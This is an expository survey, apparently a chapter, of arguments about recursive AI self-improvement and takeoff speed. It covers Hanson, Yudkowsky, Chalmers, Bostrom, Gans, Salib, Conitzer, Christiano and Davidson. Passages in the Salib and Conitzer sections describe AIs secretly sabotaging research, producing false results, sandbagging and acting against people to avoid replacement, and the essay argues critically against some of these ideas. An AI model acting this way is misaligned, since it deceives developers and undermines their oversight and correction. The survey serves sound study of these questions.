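
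Yudkowsky proposed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs or changes its structure, as one of the main factors in how far a winner pulls ahead. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he did not see why AIs would build on earlier wins more than human tool teams do. Engelbart's failure is good evidence about teams of people with better tools, but it cannot settle this dispute because Yudkowsky's claim is about a case that had not yet occurred.

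Their disagreement was partly about what Hanson called "lumpy design", meaning how much quality depends on a few crucial choices. If an AI's quality depends on a single insight worth 100 points, and each team has an even chance of finding it, about half the teams score 100 and the rest score nothing. If quality depends instead on 100 separate insights worth one point each, with the same odds for each, nearly all teams score between 40 and 60. The leader then has only a small advantage, which rivals can reduce by copying. Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the factors that keep competitors close together.

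Hanson also thought that major innovations had come to spread more evenly over the course of history. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any others, but farming and industry spread far more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily over time. Yudkowsky accepted every factor Hanson listed, and added that competitors are more likely to share what they know if they have the same values.

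Hanson also expected growth to accelerate enormously. In work from 1998, he had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so that money spent on hardware buys workers. He predicted that the world economy would take between a month and a year to double. At one doubling a month, output grows about 4,000-fold in a year. The two men disagreed mostly about whether the acceleration would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

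Motives were a minor topic in these exchanges. In reply to Hanson's list, Yudkowsky named several factors that other people tended to emphasise, including ambition. He wrote that competitors that "somehow manage not to want superior positions" will probably not achieve them. He also objected when Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky reserved the word for an AI's final goals and behaviour. He suggested that Hanson's post should have been titled "Local vs. Global Takeoff", since it was about growth rather than goals.

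In 2007, Hall had reached a conclusion close to Hanson's, arguing that unlimited improvement needs a community of machines. But a single project, rather than a whole economy, could contain that community. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal. A billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. With enough computers, one project could then produce Hanson's thousands of small insights internally. This would help less if many of those insights come from trying things out in the world, where many different users have an advantage over copies.

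### Chalmers's argument and its exceptions

Chalmers put Good's argument into explicit premises in 2010. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
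2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will arrive, loosely speaking, within centuries. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", where a *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

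Chalmers bases the first premise partly on evolution. It produced human intelligence without foresight, so he argues that people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

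The third premise contains the feedback. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, the proportionality thesis implies that it can create a system more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio, and that each later system can do the same. With a ratio of 1.1, the sequence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Chalmers only needs the thesis to be true of some type of machine that people can build, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

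But proportionality does not determine how long each generation takes, and 49 generations take about four years at a month each or nearly five centuries at a decade each. Chalmers separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, an argument he credits to Solomonoff and illustrates with a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the total never exceeds four years.

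Explosions in intelligence and speed can occur separately, but Chalmers also describes a case that combines them. Each machine takes two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each generation therefore takes half as long as the one before, and the whole sequence fits into four years. After ten generations, only about a day and a half remains, and the machines are about 1,000 times as fast as the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Nearly all the growth in intelligence would have to happen in that last day and a half, so the sudden rise comes from the assumption about speed. Chalmers acknowledges that the laws of physics would stop such a sequence. Yudkowsky had already marked his article obsolete by then.

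Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", and he counts a lack of motivation as a defeater, along with wars and a shortage of resources. Prinz (2013), summarizing the argument, also lists lack of motivation and natural disasters among the things that could prevent the outcome. None of the premises relies on a machine's wish to improve itself to start the process or keep it going.

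Chalmers does assume some motive, however. In a footnote he explains that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. His argument therefore depends on sufficient motivation, which he treats as the normal case. In terms of the growth formula, he assumes u is above zero and discusses what might reduce it. He doesn't say whose motivation it has to be, but at the early stages it could only be human.

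Chalmers comes closest to treating a motive as a cause in a reply he offers to defenders of the argument. They could say that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better machines would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that machine is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it and block the path to superintelligence. Later in the article, he also cites Omohundro's papers as further reading on how people might constrain an AI's values.

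Human reluctance might not last either. When Chalmers spoke about this at West Point, someone asked whether the United States government would try to prevent human-level AI because of the danger of an intelligence explosion. The cadets and staff generally agreed that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. If they were right, competition between countries would keep people working on better machines, whatever goals the machines had.

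### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* appeared in 2013, five years after his debate with Hanson. He quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg, which found several models of rapid economic and technological growth but "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. Hanson's equations, for example, describe growth in the number of workers with human-level ability, but leave out machines that are smarter than any human and can invent even smarter ones.

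Yudkowsky thought the missing quantity was the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking. He called the size of the returns an open problem and described three possibilities, using k as a metaphor.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Suppose the gain from work equals its base-10 logarithm, so 1,000 units of work produce a gain of 3. If the AI adds that gain to its effort, the next gain is only 3.0013, and further rounds change almost nothing. In this world, a million copies of an artificial John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one copy. Engineers might build one and find it a poor investment, because the historical von Neumann and his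 contemporaries had already made the easier discoveries.

In the second possibility, the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they discover. A single AI would be a tiny part of that economy, so AIs would speed up growth gradually as they became cheaper and did more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed this rough view to Hanson and noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

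In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the generations are short. The AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. By the time these gains run out, it is clever enough to design new molecular machinery and then much faster processors.

Yudkowsky argued for the third possibility and drew much of his evidence from human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into modern humans as *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, had taken to evolve into *Homo erectus*. If each step in intelligence needed exponentially more selection than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer. He took this as a sign that improvement did not get much harder, and admitted that this short version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified".

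Yudkowsky was more careful about brain size. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains and about a fifth the size of sperm whale brains. In the announcement of the report, he called it a misreading to treat the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees as the return on the extra tissue. Larger brains should evolve when the benefit of extra tissue rises, presumably because the wiring has improved. The growth of the brain is therefore evidence that better algorithms made size more valuable, but it doesn't directly measure what size achieves alone.

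The evolutionary record is still weak evidence about engineering. A step that is easy for natural selection may be hard for software designers, and vice versa. The record also has a selection effect, because only a species that had already become intelligent could ask how hard intelligence was to evolve. Humans would therefore find that their own ancestors had succeeded even if such success is very rare. Yudkowsky devotes a section to each of these problems.

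He has a stronger answer to the argument from economic growth. People have never been able to use the profits from agriculture, science or computers to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make comparable changes to itself, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than humanity's. This is a good reason not to assume that the old rate will continue, but it is weaker evidence for any particular new rate, because it identifies a feedback loop that humans lack without measuring the loop's strength.

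He therefore thought the next step was to write down each position as a curve of returns and say which historical observations would count against it, so that anyone could check his view and Hanson's against the same facts. He hoped economists would take up the work, and some later estimated returns from data on research effort.

The report gives little space to motives. A summary of Yudkowsky's views on AI preferences takes up about two of its roughly ninety pages. He assumes that an approximately rational agency, which can be a group or a single machine, will invest where it expects the highest returns. The assumption therefore covers both a company that improves its AI and an AI that improves itself.

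### Bostrom's takeoff equation

Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to the speed of takeoff. Takeoff begins when a machine reaches the general ability of a typical adult human. It ends when the machine is vastly more capable than all of humanity together. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable, although he accepts that nothing as sudden as a moderate or fast one has happened before.

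He analyses the speed with this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists that effort, so when it is high, even a lot of work improves the system little. Bostrom calls the equation only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms.

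At first, most of the effort to improve the system comes from the project's engineers and from any work elsewhere that the project can use. As the system becomes more capable, it can do more of the work itself. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point beyond which the system's own actions drive most of its improvement.

Suppose the machine's ability at the human baseline is 1, and it contributes optimization power equal to its ability. The engineers contribute a constant 9, and recalcitrance stays at 10, with time measured in years. Ability then rises at first by (9 + 1)/10 = 1 a year. The crossover comes when the machine's contribution reaches 9, matching the engineers'.

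| Years after takeoff begins | Ability if the machine helps | Ability if only the engineers work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | about 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 5.9 (crossover) | 9 | about 6.3 |
| 10 | about 18 | 10 |
| 20 | about 65 | 19 |
| 30 | about 192 | 28 |

Growth changes gradually through the crossover. The yearly gain keeps rising, but as a percentage of ability it falls from 100% at the start to 20% at the crossover, then approaches 10%. The crossover matters because the engineers' contribution soon afterwards becomes negligible and growth becomes almost purely exponential, as Bostrom says it will if recalcitrance is constant.

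Recalcitrance determines whether the result counts as an explosion. With the figures above, ability eventually doubles about every seven years. If recalcitrance were 10,000 times lower, the same machine would reach the crossover in about five hours. Bostrom suggests that doubling could take seconds in some scenarios.

Past the crossover, the equation is close to the growth formula with all of the machine's effort going into improvement. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to p = 1. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of ability, p is 0.5 and percentage growth slows down. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of ability, p is 1.5 and percentage growth speeds up. Recalcitrance can also rise at some times and fall at others. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easy while the corners and edges remain, gets harder in the middle, and becomes easy again when few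 pieces are left.

He gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A million dollars could buy thousands of times as much hardware for a program that runs on a personal computer. A machine that read very quickly, with the understanding of a ten-year-old, could master the contents of the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Progress might also be hidden. If an AI used either specialised techniques or general reasoning, whichever gave the better answer, its general reasoning could improve for years without visible effect. Once general reasoning overtook the specialised techniques, the whole system would begin to improve as quickly as general reasoning did.

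Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group discussion of the chapter, found this case weak. One objected that developers would already have used cheap hardware and available text on the way to human-level AI, so these gains would not remain to be made once they reached it. Developers have since trained language models on much of the text on the internet, well before reaching human-level AI, which supports the objection about reading. The same commenter pointed out that the hidden-progress example shows how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but gives no reason to expect low recalcitrance.

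The commenter also questioned the crossover. More people and money will probably go into a promising AI project, but many projects attract more effort without ever contributing nearly as much useful work as the rest of the world. This is Hanson's objection in Bostrom's terms. If a project depends on advances from thousands of other firms and laboratories, its system has to contribute more than all of them combined before it drives most of its own improvement. Bostrom gives no figures for how much the system or the outside world contributes. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* later criticised both Bostrom's defence and Chalmers's for relying on growth assumptions that Thorstad considered scientifically implausible.

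Bostrom's chapter on takeoff does not depend on his chapter on instrumental goals. He expects optimization power to rise because researchers work harder, projects hire more people and investors pay for more computers. He also says that a system "might use some or all" of its ability to improve itself. A machine that improved itself only because its owners told it to would fit his equation equally well.

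The two chapters are linked by the assumption that, after the crossover, the system keeps putting the same share of its ability into improvement. Each rise in ability produces a proportional rise in optimization power only if that holds. The system might do this because improvement is a convergent instrumental goal, or because a company that profits from each better version instructs it to, and the equation gives the same curve in either case.

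## Objections that an AI might not want to improve itself, 2017 to 2026

If nobody tells an AI to keep improving, it needs a reason from its own goals, and Omohundro argued that almost any goal would provide one. But an AI that builds a more capable successor could fail to achieve its goals if the successor wants something different. People who fear advanced AI mostly fear the same thing, a system that is more capable than they are and has different goals.

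Good's reluctant machine refused to design its replacement because it selfishly wanted to keep its job. The later objection doesn't require selfishness. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would also have reason to refuse if it expected its successor to make something else. This objection shares the drive reading's premise that an AI does whatever serves its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom had seen that self-improvement could put an AI's goals at risk, but they mostly expected the AI to proceed carefully.

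### Gans's paperclip economy

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote the first formal version of the objection in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts with Bostrom's example of an AI so good at making paperclips that it uses up all the world's resources. He places this AI in a "jungle" economy, where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns at no cost. People range in strength from 0 to 1, and the AI starts at 0. It can buy strength, and each increase lets it rob more people.

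Suppose people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly over the range, so that each extra 0.01 of strength brings one more unit within the AI's reach. If gaining that much strength uses half a unit, every increase brings in more than it uses, and the AI continues until it is stronger than everyone. It uses 50 units to gain strength and seizes all 100, leaving people with nothing. If the same increase used two units, the AI would not add any strength.

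Gans then adds two assumptions about how an AI gains strength:

1. An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires abilities specific to gaining power.

Together they mean that, to gain power, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a separate AI whose goal is power. The new AI would be stronger and would take all the paperclip AI's resources, leaving it unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI would make some without the power-seeking AI, so it never switches that AI on. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get resources only through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off.

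The model does not predict that AIs will stop improving. The paperclip AI still switches on research AIs, such as one that looks for ways to turn wood into metal, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. But research and power are hard to separate outside the model, since an AI that was very good at designing other AIs could probably use that skill to gain power. The paperclip AI would then have reason to fear its research AIs.

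One of the two objections Gans raises himself is that the paperclip AI might give the power-seeking AI a safer goal, such as gathering resources, handing them over and then stopping. He doubts this would work, because the second AI could never be certain it had finished and might keep gathering power in case it needed more. This is much like Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and the same objection applies.

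The other objection is that an AI might be able to change itself directly and still keep its original goals. Gans writes that he cannot answer this in his paper, and accepts that the paperclip AI could then take everything. His result therefore depends heavily on the first assumption, that an AI cannot improve without employing a separate AI.

### A successor that casts its paperclips

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, dropped that assumption in a paper he first posted in May 2023. Lawfare, a legal publication, ran a version a year later. Salib takes the usual case for AI danger as given, including the claim that *alignment*, giving an AI the goals its maker intends, is hard. He then puts an AI in the maker's position. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it would act as if it did.

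In his main example, a paperclip-making AI called AI1 considers building a more capable system, AI2. AI1 could choose AI2's goal in several ways:

- It could tell AI2 to collect steel. AI2 might then start taking apart the hardware that AI1 runs on.
- It could give AI2 a copy of its own goal. If AI1's goal counts only the paperclips that AI1 makes, the copy counts only those that AI2 makes, and the two compete for metal.
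- It could connect both systems to a single score, stored in one place, so that whatever raises the score for one raises it for the other.

An AI trained to raise a score may not end up caring about the score, so the shared score may be less safe than it looks. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success during training. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

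In the same way, AI1 might have learned to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. AI2 might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. The shared score would rise, but AI2 would be using metal that AI1 wanted to bend. AI1 could not easily pass its real goal on to AI2, because training has spread that goal across billions of numbers that AI1 does not know how to interpret.

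AI1 runs the same risk if it retrains itself, so Good's remedy of gradual upgrades would not help it. AI1 also could not rely on reversing a bad change. Salib, replying to readers online as petersalib, argued that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals.

This is a good reason for caution, but whether AI1 should refuse depends on what it could gain. Suppose improvement lets AI1 bend 20% more metal if its goal survives, and no metal gets bent if the goal is lost. If AI1 cares about the average result, it should improve only if the goal has more than an 83% chance of surviving. If improvement would let it bend ten times as much metal, any chance above 10% is enough. High returns to improvement would therefore strengthen the feedback and also make an AI more willing to take the risk.

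The calculation also assumes that AI1 can carry on as it is if it declines to improve. But Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models when they develop better ones. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has much less to lose from a risky improvement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that a self-preserving AI that knows a new version will replace it may have an urgent reason to act against people, even if it is unsure its plan will work.

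### Which ability comes first

An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it sees the risk, and it can stop holding back once it knows how to align its successor. Salib therefore considers the six possible orders in which an AI could become able to improve itself, see the risk and align a successor. The last column of the table gives his initial estimate of the danger to people for each order.

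| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
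| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

If AI1 can improve itself before it sees the risk, it might build the metal-casting AI2. AI2 might be clever enough to see that its own successor could prefer some other method, in which case it would not build one. If AI1 sees the risk first, it remains a metal-bending AI until it can build a better one that also values bending. If it learns to align successors first, it can build a series of ever more capable metal-bending AIs without pausing. People would be in danger because none of these systems shares human goals.

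Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment. To recognize the risk, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement requires the same understanding, plus advanced skill in AI research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals. People fit this pattern, since most can understand the risk, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

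He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". This would give people time to solve alignment before the AIs did. On a Lawfare podcast he made the more modest claim that the danger is "somewhat lower" than the standard account suggests if the ability to see the risk comes first.

The ranking is less secure for self-improvement that an AI does not plan. Eurisko rewrote some of its own rules with no awareness of having goals to protect. Salib acknowledges that people might use narrow AI systems with no such awareness to improve AI, and he calls this a serious danger. But he does not count it as self-improvement, because he is answering the argument that a rational AI would improve itself to serve its goals. That limit is reasonable for his argument, but the feedback reading also includes these systems.

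An AI may also be able to explain a risk without acting on it. When Salib asked, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, could explain why one AI might endanger another. This is evidence that the model could reproduce the argument, but much weaker evidence that it had lasting goals of its own or would refuse to help train a successor.

Salib also argues that most of the dangerous orders in which AIs could gain these abilities would be good news if they were likely. If AIs usually learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should be able to solve alignment soon. This assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as it is for AIs.

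### Safer ways to improve

An AI could become more capable without new training. Faster processors would let it do the same thinking in less time, and extra copies would let it work on many problems at once. Neither change alters the numbers that encode its goals, so the AI doesn't seem to face an alignment problem in making either one.

Salib replies that if AI1 wants to maximise the metal that AI1 itself bends, each copy will want to maximise its own share, and the copies will become rivals. He expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, can behave in ways that none of their members wants. For new hardware, AI1 might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. A much faster AI might also develop new priorities, because different things would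 seem worth doing at that speed.

These difficulties seem manageable in many cases. AI1 could give its copies short tasks and then delete them before they had much chance to compete, and it could rent computers instead of building a factory. Writing as petersalib, he agreed with commenters that a modest increase in processor speed was unlikely to change an AI's goals. He suggested limiting the argument to "improvements that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in the model's goals", and thought safer improvements were less likely to transform an AI's abilities.

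Under this definition, the claim that self-improvement endangers an AI's goals is nearly a tautology. It remains unclear how much an AI could gain from the safer kinds of improvement. Some of the growth arguments, such as Chalmers's speed explosion and Bostrom's "copy clan" of nearly identical programs, depend on these safer kinds. If they took an AI well beyond human ability, it could return to the riskier improvements later with a much better chance of solving alignment.

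The difficulty of alignment might also depend on the goal. People want many things, disagree about them and cannot describe them precisely. An AI that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips could perhaps write that goal into its successor and check that it was still there. Such an AI would have less reason to avoid improving itself than one with humane and complicated goals. It could also solve its own alignment problem long before people solved theirs, so Salib could not infer from its success that people would soon succeed.

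His account of goal misgeneralization is a partial answer. A simple goal is easy to pass on only if the AI can state it and knows how to build a system that follows it. "Bend metal" is simple in English, but AI1 would have to find out that this is what it values and then make sure that training gave AI2 the same goal.

An AI might get around this by switching to a different design. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI produced by today's training methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible one. The supplement also states the drive reading, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," and gives the same reason as Omohundro.

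The supplement and Salib's paper disagree mainly about an AI that can make itself more capable but cannot yet predict how this will affect its goals. According to the supplement, today's AIs do not understand their own workings and cannot reshape themselves at will. It predicts that AIs will do so freely at some later stage, perhaps once they understand themselves. By then, an AI might also be nearly able to align its successors, and Salib agrees that such an AI would have little reason to wait before improving itself.

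The supplement gives one reason why even this AI might improve itself. It describes an AI as a mixture of odd drives that may conflict, and argues that the AI will fix whatever it now considers a flaw. For example, an AI that started with something like curiosity might replace it with a colder calculation of what information is worth. AI1 would lose everything if its single fixed goal changed, but an AI that is dissatisfied with some of its drives has less to protect and might welcome some of the changes AI1 would fear.

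### Whether unwilling AIs could stop the work

Even if every AI preferred not to improve itself, each might still do it for fear that the others would. Salib argues that AIs could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might show each other their code, or predict one another's choices because they are exact copies. There might also be very few of them at first.

How much this would help depends on the kind of race. Salib notes that an AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) works through the alternatives for two companies or countries deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, and both players suffer the expected damage, whoever causes it. The table shows the result for one player in two of his cases.

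| Case | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 0.75 from each process | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Damage of 1.5, the same for one process or two | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the damage from two processes adds up, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always does better by starting, but both would be better off if neither started. When a second process adds no further damage, a player should start only if the other does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is already lighting candles, the other loses nothing more by lighting some too, but neither has a reason to go first.

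In the flammable-house case, each AI would only need to see that the others were holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to start improving itself, so each would have to make its restraint depend on that of the others. Shared code could make this possible, but only if the AIs could understand it. Salib concedes that understanding the code may be hard, and much the same problem prevents AI1 from reading its own goals.

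Conitzer's players are human organisations, and people decide whether to start, which limits how much an AI's reluctance can achieve. Salib accepts that people would probably keep building more capable AIs even if existing ones declined to help, and that each new AI would make cooperation among AIs harder. He suggests that AIs might then resist their developers by corrupting data, adding bugs to code, damaging hardware or producing false results, and he presents this as a way they might save people from building a dangerous superintelligence. But AIs that could secretly sabotage research across the world would already be dangerous, and they would have just as much reason to sabotage attempts to change their goals.

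Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so from this single general instruction, with little sign of reluctance. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and tested many changes, apparently with some success. The trial is only weak evidence about how an AI would treat a real successor, because the new model was far weaker than the AI that trained it and posed no threat of replacing it. But it shows that an AI can start this kind of work without any wish to improve itself.

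An unwilling AI would therefore affect the feedback process mainly by doing less than its developers asked. In the growth formula, this would lower u, the share of effort that goes into improvement, without changing the returns. Suppose ability grows by 10% a year with full effort and p = 1. An AI that secretly made a quarter of the effort would take about 28 years to double its ability instead of 7. In those 7 years, its ability would grow by about 19%, while that of a rival developer's willing AI would double. Developers who noticed the gap could retrain the unwilling AI or give the work to a different one, so it could delay progress for long only if it hid its reduced effort and other capable AIs held back too.

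## Takeoff models built on research effort, 2017 to 2026

While Gans and Salib were writing about paperclip machines that decide whether to improve themselves, economists and forecasters were building models of takeoff in which no machine makes that decision. They treated AI progress as the output of a research industry that uses people, computers and, increasingly, AI systems, and asked how much progress would speed up as AI systems did more of the research.

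*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economic literature to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived conditions under which automation by AI could accelerate economic growth. Economists already had models in which research produces new ideas, which may get harder to find. If AI does the research, better AI also adds to the research effort. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns.

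### Christiano's slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, argued that takeoff would probably be slow because it is easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Someone would therefore probably build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, before anyone built AGI. The worse version would still be extremely useful, so it would enormously change economic growth and military power before AGI arrived. The same argument applies to self-improvement. AIs that are mediocre at AI research should exist before any that are excellent at it, and they will already have sped up the research.

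Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and at recent rates the world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

The argument assumes that usefulness rises smoothly with quality. Fermi's uranium pile is a counterexample, because a slightly smaller pile would not have produced a slightly weaker self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the post passage by passage. Christiano had written that the main disagreement was about the world before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected to "sooner" because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later in calendar time,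 and sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

Neither of them could settle the matter by argument alone, because it depends on how much research a mediocre AI researcher can do. Christiano's post nevertheless moved the start of the feedback process from a machine that surpasses every human designer, as in Good's intelligence explosion, to assistants that are less capable than their employers.

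### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned this picture into a simulation. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post from January 2023 about his draft report, AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute, meaning the computing power that developers use to train a system, and with more work on algorithms. The loop has four steps:

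1. As AI becomes more valuable, investors spend more on computers for training it.
2. Hardware research makes each dollar buy more computing power, and software research makes each unit of computing power go further. Multiplying the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms gives *effective compute*.
3. With more effective compute, AI systems can do a larger share of all work, including hardware and software research.
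4. The extra research speeds up the second step.

Bostrom's takeoff equation had a single term for all design effort, but Davidson's model calculates where that effort comes from and what it costs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for Davidson's model. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, lets readers change the assumptions and rerun the simulation.

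Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicted this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. The review compares the result to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

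An invented example shows how such a figure is calculated. Suppose that AI able to do every job needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing this gap takes four years. If automated research raises the growth to thirtyfold in the second year and a hundredfold in the third, it takes about two years and nine months. The result therefore depends more on the size of the gap than on the feedback, at least at first, and nobody can measure the gap before AI has crossed it.

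### Returns to software research

Davidson and Daniel Eth examined a narrower case in their 2025 report for Forethought. They assumed that AI systems did all AI research and that the supply of computer hardware had stopped growing. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they meant algorithms, training data, and the tools and instructions that developers build around a model. If software progress still kept accelerating, they called this a *software intelligence explosion*.

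Their simplest illustration starts with one AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AGIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AGIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two AGIs finish it in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

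The report summarises this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when it lets AI systems do as much extra research as running twice as many copies would. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

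| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | over 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 12 months | about 8.5 months | about 6 months | about 3.3 years |

On these assumptions, the exponent in the growth formula is p = 2 − 1/r. An r of 1 gives p = 1, or steady exponential growth, and an r of 2 gives p = 1.5, the case in which the formula diverges. An r of 0.5 gives p = 0, so software improves by the same absolute amount each month.

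The calculation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. People who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". If doubling the workforce raised progress by only 41%, the durations for r = 2 would be 12, 10 and 8.5 months. Progress would still accelerate, but less sharply. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up to the report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, includes this effect, the initial speed-up from automation, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

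The initial speed-up could be large whatever the value of r. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same computers to run many copies. In its report, Forethought estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a leading system in 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million of them would replace only a few thousand people, but efficiency improvements would soon reduce the computation needed.

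A process that slows down can therefore still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress when they wrote, which included gains from better and more plentiful hardware.

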